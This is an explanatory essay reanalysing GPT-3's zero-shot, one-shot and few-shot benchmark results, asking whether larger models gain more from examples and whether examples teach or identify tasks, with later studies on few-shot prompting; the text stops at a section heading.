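# GPT-3's few-shot results as evidence for the scaling hypothesis and for capability overhangs

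## What GPT-3 was and how it was tested

GPT-3 is a language model, a neural network that continues text, which OpenAI described in May 2020 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020). It was about ten times the size of the largest comparable model before it. The paper reported that GPT-3 could translate, answer trivia questions, unscramble words and do short sums when its input began with a few worked examples. OpenAI had not retrained it for any of these tasks, and the examples tended to help large models more than small ones. Over the following year, writers concerned with AI safety concluded that size alone produces abilities nobody designed, and that such abilities can go unused in a finished model until someone finds the right words to bring them out. How far the results support either conclusion depends a good deal on what OpenAI trained and how it measured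 performance.

### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 in the GPT models). Given some text, the model outputs the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. In *Foundations of Natural Language Processing*, a lecture at the University of Edinburgh, Lapata gives the example "ICML 2021 is hosted", after which a model might give "online" a probability of 0.20, "virtually" 0.12 and "by" 0.08. To write a passage, the software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

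What the model outputs depends on its parameters, also called weights: the numbers that the network uses to combine its inputs. Training starts from random values and nudges them, batch after batch, so that the token which really came next gets a higher probability. The training loss measures how far there is still to go. For a text of n tokens it is

L = −(1/n) · Σ ln p(token | all tokens before it)

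In Lapata's example, the loss on the next token is −ln 0.20, or 1.61, if the real continuation was "online", and 2.53 if it was "by". A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Researchers often quote perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power L. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

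In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper on GPT-3's predecessor GPT-2, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) speculated about why learning to predict text might also teach a network to translate. They suggested that web pages contain many accidental demonstrations of tasks, such as a French phrase followed by its English meaning, and that a large enough network would begin to learn those tasks because doing so improves its predictions.

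Until GPT-3, the usual way to get good results on a task was fine-tuning. Engineers trained an already trained network further on labelled examples of the task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands, which changed its weights and produced a model specialised for that task. Brown and colleagues instead left GPT-3's weights unchanged and put all the information about the task in the prompt, the text that the model then continued.

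### Zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot prompts

The paper explains its three test conditions with a toy translation task, which Lapata's lecture also uses:

```
Zero-shot:   Translate English to French:
             cheese =>

One-shot:    Translate English to French:
             sea otter => loutre de mer
             cheese =>

Few-shot:    Translate English to French:
             sea otter => loutre de mer
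             peppermint => menthe poivrée
             plush giraffe => girafe peluche
             cheese =>
```

In each case the correct continuation is "fromage". The model's weights are the same in all three conditions, so the examples affect its output only while they are in the prompt. Brown and colleagues call this in-context learning, and say in a footnote that the term leaves open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from its training.

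On some tasks, the prompts that produced the published scores differed in wording as well as in the number of examples. The paper's appendix shows that Brown and colleagues wrote the zero-shot translation prompt as a question, "What is the French translation of", followed by the sentence, and the one-shot and few-shot prompts as bare pairs of sentences joined by an equals sign. In LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, only the one-shot and few-shot versions had a blank to fill in. On such tasks, the few-shot gap, meaning the few-shot score minus the zero-shot score, combines the effects of adding examples and changing the format.

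### The eight models

OpenAI trained eight models of different sizes in the same way. Strictly, GPT-3 is the name of the largest. Each model processed 300 billion tokens in training, and the last column below shows the number of tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Layers | Training tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 12 | 2,400 |
| 350 million | 24 | 860 |
| 760 million | 24 | 390 |
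| 1.3 billion | 24 | 230 |
| 2.7 billion | 32 | 110 |
| 6.7 billion | 32 | 45 |
| 13 billion | 40 | 23 |
| 175 billion | 96 | 1.7 |

Every model in this series was trained on the same amount of text, so "scale" in the paper's graphs means the number of parameters and the computing power (compute) that rises with it. By the usual estimate of six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, the largest model took about 1,400 times as much compute as the smallest. The series cannot show what more data would have done. The model sizes are also unevenly spaced. Each of the first six steps multiplies the number of parameters by between 1.7 and 2.8, and the last multiplies it by more than 13. When a score leaps at 175 billion parameters, some of the leap may reflect the size of that last step.

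A filtered version of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplied 60% of the text GPT-3 was trained on. The rest came from pages linked on Reddit, two collections of books and English Wikipedia. About 93% of the words were English. OpenAI tried to remove passages that overlapped with its test questions, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. Instead, OpenAI estimated how much the overlap had affected the scores, judged the effect minimal for most datasets, and marked or withheld the results it distrusted.

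All eight models had a context window of 2,048 tokens, the most text a model can take into account at once. This limited the number of examples, which the paper calls K, usually to between 10 and 100. The researchers drew the examples at random from the task's training set, using 64 for trivia questions and 50 for arithmetic, but only 5 for CoQA, a test of conversation about long passages. More examples usually helped, but not always. Where a dataset had separate development and test questions, the researchers tried a few values of K on the development questions and used the best one on the test questions, so a few-shot score can reflect a small search for a good K.

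### How answers became scores

On multiple-choice questions the model never had to write an answer. One question in ARC, a set of school science problems, asks which skin surface will produce the most heat when George rubs his hands: dry palms, wet palms, or palms covered with oil or with lotion. The testing software placed each option after the question, read off the probability that the model gave to those words, and counted the most probable option as the model's choice. A long option multiplies together more numbers below one, so the authors normally compared probability per token. For ARC and two other datasets they used a different correction, which had raised scores on the development questions:

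P(option | question) / P(option | "Answer:")

Dividing in this way removes the advantage an option would get just from being a common phrase. They scored true-or-false tasks like any other multiple choice, with the options labelled "True" and "False" because "True" carries more meaning than "1" in the ordinary text the model was trained on.

For tasks with open answers, the model generated text using beam search, keeping the four most promising partial answers at each step. The software then compared the result with a reference answer. Depending on the dataset, the measure was exact match, F1 (which gives credit for shared words) or BLEU (which counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with a human one). TriviaQA accepts several variants of an answer, so both "Duchamp" and "R.Mutt", a name Duchamp once used to sign a work, are correct for the painter of *Nude Descending a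 Staircase*.

Random guessing scores 25% on questions with four options and 50% on questions with two, but close to zero on open-answer questions graded by exact match. Under exact match, a correct answer in the wrong form is also marked wrong, and a few examples in the prompt are a very effective way to show the right form. For this reason alone, open-answer tasks should gain more from examples.

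### The loss power law

GPT-3 was in part a test of a forecast. In January 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had measured how the loss falls as models grow. Several of them went on to work on GPT-3. When neither data nor model size holds training back, they found, the loss follows a power law in the compute C:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where C₀ is a constant that depends on details such as the vocabulary. The exponent is small. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. The laws for model size and for data have slightly larger exponents, 0.076 and 0.095, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sums them up as diminishing returns, with each doubling worth only a few percent.

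Taking logarithms of both sides turns the curve into a straight line with a slope of −0.050. In this literature, "smooth" means that the measured losses lie close to such a line, without plateaus or sudden drops, so researchers can use runs with small models to forecast the loss of a larger one. Kaplan and colleagues found that the pattern held over eight orders of magnitude in compute. Brown and colleagues extended the range by two more orders of magnitude and found at most a slight departure from the line.

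The loss can fall steadily while the score on one task stays flat for a long time and then jumps. This is because the loss is an average over every kind of token in the text, and the tokens that bear on, say, three-digit addition are a tiny share of them. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the GPT-3 paper, argues that improvements in loss went together with consistent gains over a broad range of tasks, but that is a separate finding that the power law does not imply.

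The law is also an empirical fit, not a theorem. Kaplan and colleagues noted that the trend must flatten before the loss reaches zero. A more recent textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), gives the formula as L∞ + A·C^−α, where L∞ is a floor that no amount of compute removes, and treats it as a local fit whose slope can differ between regimes.

### What had changed since GPT-2

GPT-3 had the same architecture as GPT-2 except for a change in the pattern of attention, the mechanism by which the network relates one token to others. The main difference was scale. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, a context window of 1,024 tokens and 40 gigabytes of training text. GPT-3 had 117 times as many parameters, twice the context window and a training corpus that included 570 gigabytes of filtered Common Crawl text. It also predicted text much better than GPT-2, reducing perplexity on Penn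 Treebank, an old collection of news text, from 35.8 to 20.5.

The testing was more novel. Radford and colleagues had presented all of their GPT-2 results as zero-shot. To get a summary, they put "TL;DR:" after a news article and had the model continue the text. The label was slightly loose, because their prompts for translation and for one set of factual questions contained example pairs to help the model infer what they wanted. Even with those examples, GPT-2 answered only 4.1% of the factual questions correctly. The GPT-3 paper deliberately varied the number of examples, across dozens of tasks and eight model sizes. This made it possible to test whether the benefit of examples grows with scale.

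People disagreed early on about how significant GPT-3's abilities were. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a discussion among researchers, records that participants found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from a larger model and more data. Others saw GPT-3 as just the same method at a larger scale.

### Release and reception

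The paper came out in late May 2020 and drew little notice at first. Some of the earliest arguments over it took place on personal blogs and on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in the risks of advanced AI, where users were discussing the announcement by 30 May. The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, led with GPT-3 on 3 June.

Two writers from those weeks recur in the later debate. Gwern Branwen, usually cited as Gwern, is an independent essayist who had earlier fine-tuned GPT-2 to write poetry. Gwern's long commentary on the paper, published in the monthly newsletter *May 2020 News* (Gwern, 2020), became *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the best-known argument that scale is most of what intelligence requires. The other writer, nostalgebraist, is a pseudonymous blogger who used GPT-2 heavily and ran a Tumblr bot built on it. In *GPT-3*, nostalgebraist (2020) called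 the paper a disappointment and the model "just a bigger GPT-2".

At that point neither could experiment with the model. That began to change on 11 June, when OpenAI (2020) announced an API, a service through which outside programs could send GPT-3 a prompt and get back a continuation. The company described the method as "programming" the model by showing it a few examples. It limited access to an invited group, partly because it could not foresee every misuse and wanted to be able to cut users off. Gwern was using the API to try out poems and puns that same month. More people got access in July, and *MIT Technology Review* covered the resulting excitement in *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good*. By 22 September, when it licensed the model to Microsoft, OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications for access.

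The API surprised nostalgebraist, who admitted this in a later note on the post. When writing the post, nostalgebraist had assumed that nobody would use few-shot prompts in practice and that OpenAI reported the scores only for what they showed about the model.

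## The gap between few-shot and zero-shot scores

When a model's few-shot score is higher than its zero-shot score, that shows only that examples help that model. Brown and colleagues made the stronger claim that the gap between the two scores tends to widen as models grow. If large models only knew more than small ones, both scores would rise, but the gap might not change. A widening gap suggests that large models also get more out of the same examples, which is why the claim matters for arguments about scale. But the gap also widens when the zero-shot score lags for an unrelated reason, such as an awkward prompt.

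Two graphs near the start of the paper show larger models gaining more from examples in the prompt. One plots a task called symbol insertion, in which the model receives a word with stray spaces and punctuation, such as "r e!c.i p r o.c a/l", and has to write "reciprocal". Accuracy climbs with the number of examples, and climbs more steeply for larger models. nostalgebraist read this as a claim that size and examples interact, yielding more together than the sum of their separate benefits. The other graph averages scores on 42 benchmarks. The zero-shot average rises steadily with model size, and the few-shot average rises faster.

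The caption to that second graph says that larger models are "more proficient at in-context learning". The main text is more careful. It says that the gap "often grows" with model size, "perhaps suggesting" greater proficiency, and warns that the average is not "a rigorous or meaningful benchmark in itself".

### What the average contains

An appendix to the paper lists the score of every model on every task with each kind of prompt. It has 41 rows of accuracies and one of exact matches, presumably the 42 benchmarks in the graph. OpenAI invented fifteen of these tasks for the paper: ten kinds of arithmetic problem and five kinds of word puzzle, symbol insertion among them. Of the other 27, one is unusable for this purpose, because every model has a zero-shot score of exactly zero on it. That is WiC, a test of word meanings. Leaving it out and averaging the gaps within each group gives the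 following, in percentage points:

| Average few-shot gap | 350 million | 13 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 invented tasks | 1.1 | 12.4 | 24.8 |
| 26 other benchmarks | 1.6 | 5.9 | 7.3 |

The gap widens in both groups. Over the last step, from 13 to 175 billion parameters, it widens by about 12 points on the invented tasks and by 1.4 on the rest. If all 42 rows count equally, the invented tasks account for roughly four fifths of that increase. OpenAI had a good reason to devise them, since it wanted problems that were unlikely to be in the training data. Still, the slope of the average depends heavily on including fifteen puzzles of two closely related kinds.

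### Individual benchmarks

The gap between GPT-3's published few-shot and zero-shot scores varies by benchmark. SuperGLUE is a set of eight language-understanding tests, WebQuestions is a set of factual questions, and HellaSwag is a test of choosing the right ending for a story or a set of instructions.

| Benchmark | 125 million: zero-shot, few-shot | Gap | 175 billion: zero-shot, few-shot | Gap |
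|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE average | 40.6, 50.2 | +9.6 | 58.2, 73.2 | +15.0 |
| WebQuestions | 1.8, 5.5 | +3.7 | 14.4, 41.5 | +27.1 |
| Symbol insertion | 0.0, 0.1 | +0.1 | 8.3, 67.2 | +58.9 |
| LAMBADA | 42.7, 22.0 | −20.7 | 76.2, 86.4 | +10.2 |
| TriviaQA | 4.2, 7.0 | +2.8 | 64.3, 71.2 | +6.9 |
| HellaSwag | 33.7, 33.5 | −0.2 | 78.9, 79.3 | +0.4 |

On TriviaQA, the gap widened to 15.7 points at 13 billion parameters, then narrowed to 6.9 at 175 billion because the zero-shot score rose from 41.8% to 64.3%. The gap also narrowed in translation, which is not part of the 42-benchmark average. From German to English, the 1.3-billion model scored 3.6 BLEU zero-shot and 29.2 few-shot, a gap of about 26, compared with 13 at 175 billion. The gap was smaller at 175 billion parameters than at 1.3 billion in all six translation directions that OpenAI tested. The mid-sized models could already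 translate passably when they saw pairs of sentences, but the zero-shot question format elicited almost none of that ability.

WebQuestions and TriviaQA both ask for facts that the model has to recall without looking anything up, yet the largest model's zero-shot scores were 14.4% on WebQuestions and 64.3% on TriviaQA. Brown and colleagues suggest that the questions in WebQuestions, or the style of their answers, were unlike what the model had seen in training. If so, a good part of the 27-point gap between its zero-shot and few-shot scores on WebQuestions comes from the examples showing the model what kind of answer is expected. The expected answers can be odd. In the paper's appendix, the sample answer to a Natural Questions item about who played a part in a television series gives the actress's birth name, then her dates of birth and death, and only then the name she was known by.

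On HellaSwag the gap stays between −0.5 and +0.4 points at every model size. Ten of the 26 established benchmarks have a gap within 1.5 points of zero at 175 billion parameters. On all ten, the software compares the probabilities of given options, so the model has no answer format to learn. Benchmarks with no format to learn are also the best place to look for a real effect of scale, and a few of them show one. Winogrande asks which of two nouns a sentence is about, given its ending. Examples raised the score of the 350-million-parameter model by half a point, the 13-billion model by 2.1 points and the largest by 7.5 points. On multiple-choice analogies from the SAT, a US college entrance exam, the gap grew from 0.8 points at 13 billion parameters to 11.5 at 175 billion. These results are stronger evidence for the paper's claim than those on symbol insertion, although the gaps are smaller.

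The gap changes most with model size on LAMBADA, from a large loss to a clear gain, but two problems weaken this evidence. Only the prompts with examples used a fill-in-the-blank format, so the gap also depends on whether a model can understand that format. One example was not enough for that, since the one-shot score is below the zero-shot score at every size. The smallest model's few-shot score may also be wrong. It is 22.0, the same as its one-shot score, and this model's one-shot and few-shot scores also match to the last printed digit on more than a dozen other benchmarks, which hardly ever happens with the larger models. Someone may have copied one set of numbers over the other. The 350-million-parameter model is a safer starting point, and its gap on LAMBADA is −13.9.

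### The zeros on WiC

WiC tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The answer is yes or no, so guessing would get about half of the questions right, yet all eight models have a zero-shot score of 0.00. Their zero-shot outputs probably never counted as valid answers, in which case the scores don't measure whether the models could distinguish the meanings.

On WiC, the models score between 48.6% and 50.3% with one example in the prompt, and between 49.8% and 55.3% with 32. The largest model scored 49.4% on the official test set. Brown and colleagues call WiC a notable weak spot and report trying several other phrasings without success. Because the zero-shot scores are 0%, subtracting them gives a few-shot gap of 49.8 to 55.3 points, depending on the size of the model. For most of the smaller models this is the largest gap of any benchmark, but none of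 it reflects an ability to compare word meanings.

WiC is one of SuperGLUE's eight tests and counts for an eighth of the average. With WiC included, the SuperGLUE gap grows from 9.6 points in the smallest model to 15.0 in the largest. Without it, the gap is much smaller but widens by about the same amount, from 3.7 points to 9.2. The zero-shot scores also look defective on CB, another of the eight, which asks whether a passage makes a statement true, false or neither. The smallest model scores 0%, and every model except the largest scores below the one-third expected from random guessing. With both tests removed, the gap goes from −1.4 points to 6.6. It therefore still widens with model size, though the defective zero-shot scores inflate the headline figures.

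The zeros also distort a graph that the blogger nostalgebraist found discouraging. It plots the largest model's SuperGLUE score against the number of examples. After a jump from no examples to one, nostalgebraist saw "a pretty flat line", with little sign of progressive learning. In the appendix, the average rises from 58.2 to 68.9 with the first example and reaches 73.2 with 32. More than half of that first jump comes from WiC rising from zero to chance. On the other seven tests, the first example adds about 5 points and the next 31 add about 4. The later examples therefore account for a larger share of the gain than the graph suggests, though with sharply diminishing returns per example.

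### Percentage points and odds

A gap in percentage points treats a rise from 2% to 7% as equal to a rise from 50% to 55%. There is no strong reason to do so. A model that rarely gets anything right has little room to show a benefit in points, so points tend to make gaps grow as scores leave the floor. Statisticians often use log-odds for data of this kind:

log-odds(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

On this scale, equal steps multiply the odds of a correct answer by equal factors. Converting the printed scores and subtracting again gives these gaps:

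| Few-shot gap in log-odds | 350 million | 13 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQuestions | 1.47 | 1.73 | 1.44 |
| TriviaQA | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| SuperGLUE average | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Winogrande | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.39 |

In points, the WebQuestions gap nearly triples between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, from 9.4 to 27.1. In log-odds it hardly changes. Sixty-four examples multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 4.4 in the smaller model and by about 4.2 in the one 500 times its size. Symbol insertion, the paper's showpiece, has the same trouble. Its log-odds gap is 3.4 at 6.7 billion parameters, 3.7 at 13 billion and 3.1 at 175 billion, while the gap in points goes from 11 to 26 to 59. (The zero-shot scores behind the first two figures are below 1%, so those figures are rough.)

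SuperGLUE's gap grows on either scale. Starting from the smallest model, it rises in log-odds from 0.39 to 0.67, or from 0.15 to 0.45 without WiC, though the log-odds of an average over such different tests is a crude measure. Winogrande's gap also grows.

Neither scale is the correct one. Someone who wants to use the model cares about extra correct answers, which points measure. But the dependence on the choice of scale is a problem for the claim that larger models are better at learning from their prompts, because a constant benefit from examples plus a rising baseline would produce the same numbers on WebQuestions. If examples hurt a small model and help a large one, that difference holds on any scale. This happens on LAMBADA and on the conversational test CoQA, where examples lowered the 350-million-parameter model's score by 3.0 points and raised the largest model's by 3.5.

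### The dispute over the curves

nostalgebraist had complained in the May 2020 post that the SuperGLUE graph lacked error bars. In the comments below the post, the argument moved on to the many graphs in the paper's appendix, and to the few-shot scores themselves more than the gap. The blogger sorted the curves by shape. Some, including those for ANLI, MultiRC, ReCoRD and OpenBookQA, looked almost flat by 175 billion parameters and still well short of fine-tuned models. Others, such as BoolQ, CB and WSC, were too noisy to read. Winogrande, translation and a few more looked better. On this view the smooth average concealed very different trends, and on most tasks there was no clear path to human-level performance through few-shot prompting.

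Another commenter looked at the same graphs and saw something like phase changes, with scores that stayed flat or noisy across the smaller models and then rose sharply. The commenter's examples included BoolQ, CB, RTE, WSC, the reading test SQuAD 2.0, the third round of ANLI, arithmetic and symbol insertion. If such jumps happen, a task with flat scores so far might still jump at some larger model size, and nothing in the paper ruled that out. The blogger rechecked the graphs, could not tell the supposed jumps from noise, and saw no point in arguing further about how to read them.

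Part of this disagreement comes down to the number of test questions. If a model has probability p of answering a question correctly, its score on n questions has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). For four of the disputed tasks, the last step in few-shot accuracy looks like this:

| Test | Questions | 13 billion | 175 billion | Change | Standard error of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI, third round | 1,500 | 34.5 | 40.2 | 5.7 | 1.8 |
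| RTE | 277 | 60.6 | 72.9 | 12.3 | 4.0 |
| CB | 56 | 66.1 | 82.1 | 16.1 | 8.1 |
| WSC | 104 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 0.0 | 6.0 |

(The standard errors treat the two models' mistakes as independent, which is only roughly right, because both answered the same questions.)

The ANLI results support the commenter. The task is to judge whether a statement is true, false or undecided given a passage, and the questions were written to fool language models. On one round, the seven smaller models scored between 32.7% and 36.0%, about what guessing would give with the standard deviation of 1.2 points that Brown and colleagues estimate. The largest model scored more than three standard errors above the next. The rise is much smaller on the other two rounds, where the largest model scored 36.8% and 34.0%. RTE, a two-way test of whether one sentence implies another, also shows a rise that is hard to attribute to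 chance.

The CB results support the blogger. All the accuracies are multiples of 1/56, so the 16-point jump is nine questions. That is about two standard errors, and someone had picked this task from several dozen for its striking curve. On the official test set the largest model scored 75.6%, well below the 82.1% in the graph. Scores on WSC, a test of what a pronoun refers to, improved overall, but the difference between 49.0% at 1.3 billion parameters and 75.0% at 13 billion is 27 questions, too few to say much about the shape of the curve.

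Scores also vary for reasons other than sampling error. On SQuAD 2.0, the supposed jump took the few-shot F1 from 44.9 to 58.7 between 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters, but the next larger model scored only 55.9. SQuAD has several times as many questions as ANLI, so the choice of questions cannot easily explain a dip of that size. The random choice of examples or a quirk of a particular model could explain it. OpenAI trained only one model of each size, so there is no way to measure variation between models of the same size. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, the few-shot score rises late from 70.2% to 77.5%, and the gap widens from 4 to 17 points. Nearly half of that widening comes from a fall in the zero-shot score, from 66.2% to 60.5%.

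Not all of the curves the blogger called flat are flat. ReCoRD is, with the last three models scoring between 87.9% and 89.0%. But between the models with 13 and 175 billion parameters, MultiRC rises from 25.0% to 32.5% and OpenBookQA from 60.8% to 65.4%. So a few of the late rises are real, and some of the tasks still had room for improvement. It is harder to tell whether any rise was sudden, since there is no model between those two sizes.

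### What became of the gap

GPT-3's training did not teach it to treat a prompt as a request, which lowered its zero-shot scores. Instruction tuning addresses this by fine-tuning a model on many different tasks phrased as instructions. The model then tends to follow instructions given without examples, even for tasks outside the tuning set. An early case was FLAN, a model with 137 billion parameters. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) recounts that FLAN's zero-shot scores beat those of the larger GPT-3 in over 80% of evaluations. Once a model does well without examples, adding them can improve its scores less.

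By 2025, one developer was advising users to leave examples out of their prompts. DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a reasoning model, trained by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The company's report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), lists sensitivity to prompts as a limitation and says that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades its performance". It recommends describing the problem and the output format directly. The report gives no figures for this effect, and DeepSeek still used three examples when it tested the model on DROP, a reading test.

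Two later papers, both from 2026, found that some models scored lower when the prompt included examples. *Absurd World* tested a later version of R1 on logic puzzles that change the rules of familiar situations. The model solved all of them zero-shot, but between 88% and 98% with examples, depending on the rules. In *TEMPER*, instruction-tuned models averaged 80.9% on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, when told only to reason step by step, and 74.9% when the prompt also included eight worked solutions.

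*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed comparison on GSM8K. It tested three models from 2024 with 7 or 8 billion parameters, choosing the examples at random and averaging over ten runs. Mathstral, which specialises in mathematics, solved 83.8% of the problems with no examples and at most 74.2% with human-written solutions from the dataset as examples. With correct solutions that Mathstral had written itself, it scored up to 83.6%. So the drop came mainly from the human solutions, whose style differs from the model's own. Llama 3.1, a general-purpose model, improved from 67.3% without examples to as much as 80.3% with them, but adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" raised its score to 81.4% without any examples.

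The same experiment contains a more recent result like the WiC zeros. A third model, Qwen2.5, scored 3.0% with one example and 81.1% with sixteen when the scoring method looked for the final answer after four hash marks, the convention in GSM8K. The apparent improvement came entirely from learning this format, since the model scored 86.9% with one example and 84.5% with sixteen when it was asked to restate its final answer as a number.

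Examples can also lower scores when they leave out the reasoning. In *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark in Southeast Asian languages, three examples lowered scores on mathematics and science but raised them for most models on question answering and summarization. The mathematics and science examples gave only final answers, which *DeepSEA* suggests may have discouraged the models from working through the steps. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that example solutions written by strong models usually led to higher scores than the standard human-written ones. They beat zero-shot prompting only in certain configurations, such as when Qwen2.5-72B was given six of them on the harder MATH benchmark.

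All of these losses are on reasoning problems, and even DeepSeek-R1 does better with examples on at least one other kind of task. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1*, Huang and Wang (2025) had the model sort Amazon reviews into five grades from strongly negative to strongly positive. It got 76.8% right with no examples, 91.3% with 30, and 82.6% with 50. Picking the best of several settings overstates the gain a little, but with roughly 550 test reviews, a gain of 14 points is far beyond sampling error. Examples plausibly help because they show the model where these annotators drew the line between "positive" and "strongly positive", which it can't work out from general reasoning skill.

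The gap grew with model size in GPT-3, but the relation has since become irregular. *TextReasoningBench* (2026) reports that four examples typically improved GPT-5.2's text classification scores by 1 to 3%, and often improved those of the much smaller Qwen3-8B by more than 10%. Size may not explain this difference, because the two models differ in many other ways and GPT-5.2 was already above 95% on one of the tests. Comparisons within a model family avoid some of that problem. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) tested how well models follow very simple instructions about the form of an answer. Among the Qwen models, three examples helped those with 1.5, 3, 32 and 72 billion parameters but not those with 0.5, 7 and 14 billion.

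*When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (Dwivedi and Soni, 2026) tested five models on sorting 200 news articles into four topics, with zero to eight examples. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.53 without examples to 0.86 with one, then fell to 0.55 with eight. The larger Llama 3.3 70B started at 0.91 and fell to 0.64 with two examples before recovering to 0.79 with five. GPT-4o-mini and a small Gemini model changed by only a few hundredths, which is within or close to the noise for 200 articles. The first version of the scoring program missed many valid answers from the 70B model, which made its losses look far worse before Dwivedi and Soni corrected the fault.

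Natural language inference, the kind of task on which GPT-3 was weakest, no longer needs many examples. In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026) tested five instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters on three datasets for this task. A few examples covering every possible answer worked at least as well as larger sets. When the models saw only one example, which answer it illustrated significantly affected most models' results.

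GPT-3 differs somewhat from all of these models because it was a base model, trained only to predict text and never tuned to follow instructions. Developers still build base models as the first stage of newer systems, and examples in the prompt still matter a great deal for them. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on one such model, found that the quality and length of the worked solutions in the prompt could substantially change scores on reasoning tests. Longer solutions generally helped on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. For harder problems, the developers left the examples out because short demonstrations can limit the length of the model's own reasoning. Instead, they sampled many answers to each problem and counted it as solved if any answer was right. Two other models, GLM-4.5-Air and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, did substantially worse under those zero-shot conditions,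 and the developers consider the test less informative for them.

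## Whether examples in a prompt teach a task or identify it

A few examples can raise a model's score either by showing it which of its existing abilities the user wants (task location) or by teaching it to do something it could not do before (task learning).

Whether the examples teach a task or identify it affects which of two conclusions people drew from GPT-3 its results support. The same few points on a benchmark can't count fully towards both. If the examples mostly identify a task, the abilities were in the weights before anyone wrote the prompt. That supports the idea of hidden abilities, but isn't evidence about tasks that were absent from the training text. If the examples teach, GPT-3 has a general skill of picking up tasks, which is a much stronger reason to think that scale leads towards general intelligence.

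Brown and colleagues left open whether examples in a prompt teach GPT-3 a task or help it identify one it already knows. They used "meta-learning" for a process with two loops. In the outer loop, training gives the model a broad set of skills, and in the inner loop the model uses those skills to adapt to a task in the prompt, or to recognise it. Their discussion of limitations describes a spectrum that runs from examples that look just like training text, through familiar tasks in a new format or style, to skills the model acquires from scratch. They thought that translation must come from training, that unscrambling words and using nonsense words were especially likely to be learned from scratch, and that GPT-3's place on the spectrum could vary by task. In *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), the blogger nostalgebraist called their definition of meta-learning precise but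 almost tautologous, since it covers any mechanism that makes extra examples help, whereas a casual reader would take the term to mean much more.

### The word puzzles

The paper's main evidence for learning is a set of five puzzles in which the model has to recover a common English word. The few-shot prompts contained 100 solved examples.

| What happened to the letters | Example | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
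|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols inserted | s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Shuffled, except the first two and last two | opoepnnt | 8.9 | 25.9 | 39.7 |
| Rotated | lyinevitab | 3.7 | 21.7 | 37.9 |
| Shuffled, except the first and last | criroptuon | 2.3 | 8.6 | 15.1 |
| Reversed | stcejbo | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Brown and colleagues argue that GPT-3 appears to learn these tasks from the prompt, because it can rarely do them without examples and such artificial puzzles are unlikely to occur in the training text. They say they can't be certain of the second premise, but their search for overlaps between the test and training data supports it. The matches they inspected were mostly palindromes and trivial cases such as "kayak = kayak".

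The premise about zero-shot failure is weaker. All five puzzles came with the same instruction, to unscramble the letters into a word, which omits how the letters were scrambled. The examples supplied that information, so a model that could already do each puzzle would improve in the same way once they identified which one it was. Still, one example should nearly settle which puzzle it is, so identifying the puzzle does not easily explain why the other 99 examples added 16 points on rotated letters.

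Reversing a word is the simplest of the five rules, yet a hundred examples did not help GPT-3 undo it. GPT-3 reads tokens that average about 0.7 of a word, so it does not see single letters directly. The scores also roughly follow how much of the original spelling survives: all of it in order when symbols are inserted, long stretches when letters are rotated, and nothing when the word is reversed. This suggests that GPT-3 relied on something like the ability to read badly garbled text, which it could practice often on text from the web. If so, the examples taught it to apply a familiar ability in an unfamiliar setting, but could not supply an operation it lacked.

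### What a fiftieth sum could add

Arithmetic was the paper's other test of reasoning on the fly, and nostalgebraist objected in 2020 that it was a poor choice. If the model learned real arithmetic from its training text, examples should hardly matter, because it does not need to be told that the plus sign has its usual meaning. Examples would matter a great deal if the model instead had a generic ability to work with any formal system, including fake arithmetics in which the symbols mean something else. But that ability would be astonishing in a language model, and nostalgebraist doubted that OpenAI believed in it.

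The blogger's best guess was that OpenAI meant a model learns how to do a task in training and uses the prompt to identify which task to do. But the arithmetic prompts contained 50 solved problems, and it is hard to see what the fiftieth could add to the first 49, except perhaps to rule out a contrived operation that gives the same answers as addition 98% of the time.

The scores support part of this objection. On two-digit addition, GPT-3 got 76.9% with no examples, 99.6% with one and 100% with fifty, so one example produced nearly all of the gain. On three-digit addition the figures were 34.2%, 65.5% and 80.4%, and on four-digit addition 4.0%, 14.0% and 25.5%. One example was surely enough to identify the task as addition, yet further examples still raised the scores. They could hardly have taught GPT-3 to add, either. When Brown and colleagues looked at wrong answers, they often found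 a failure to carry a 1, which suggests that the model was already using an imperfect procedure. The examples seem to have made that procedure more reliable, which neither "location" nor "learning" describes very well.

### Translation without examples

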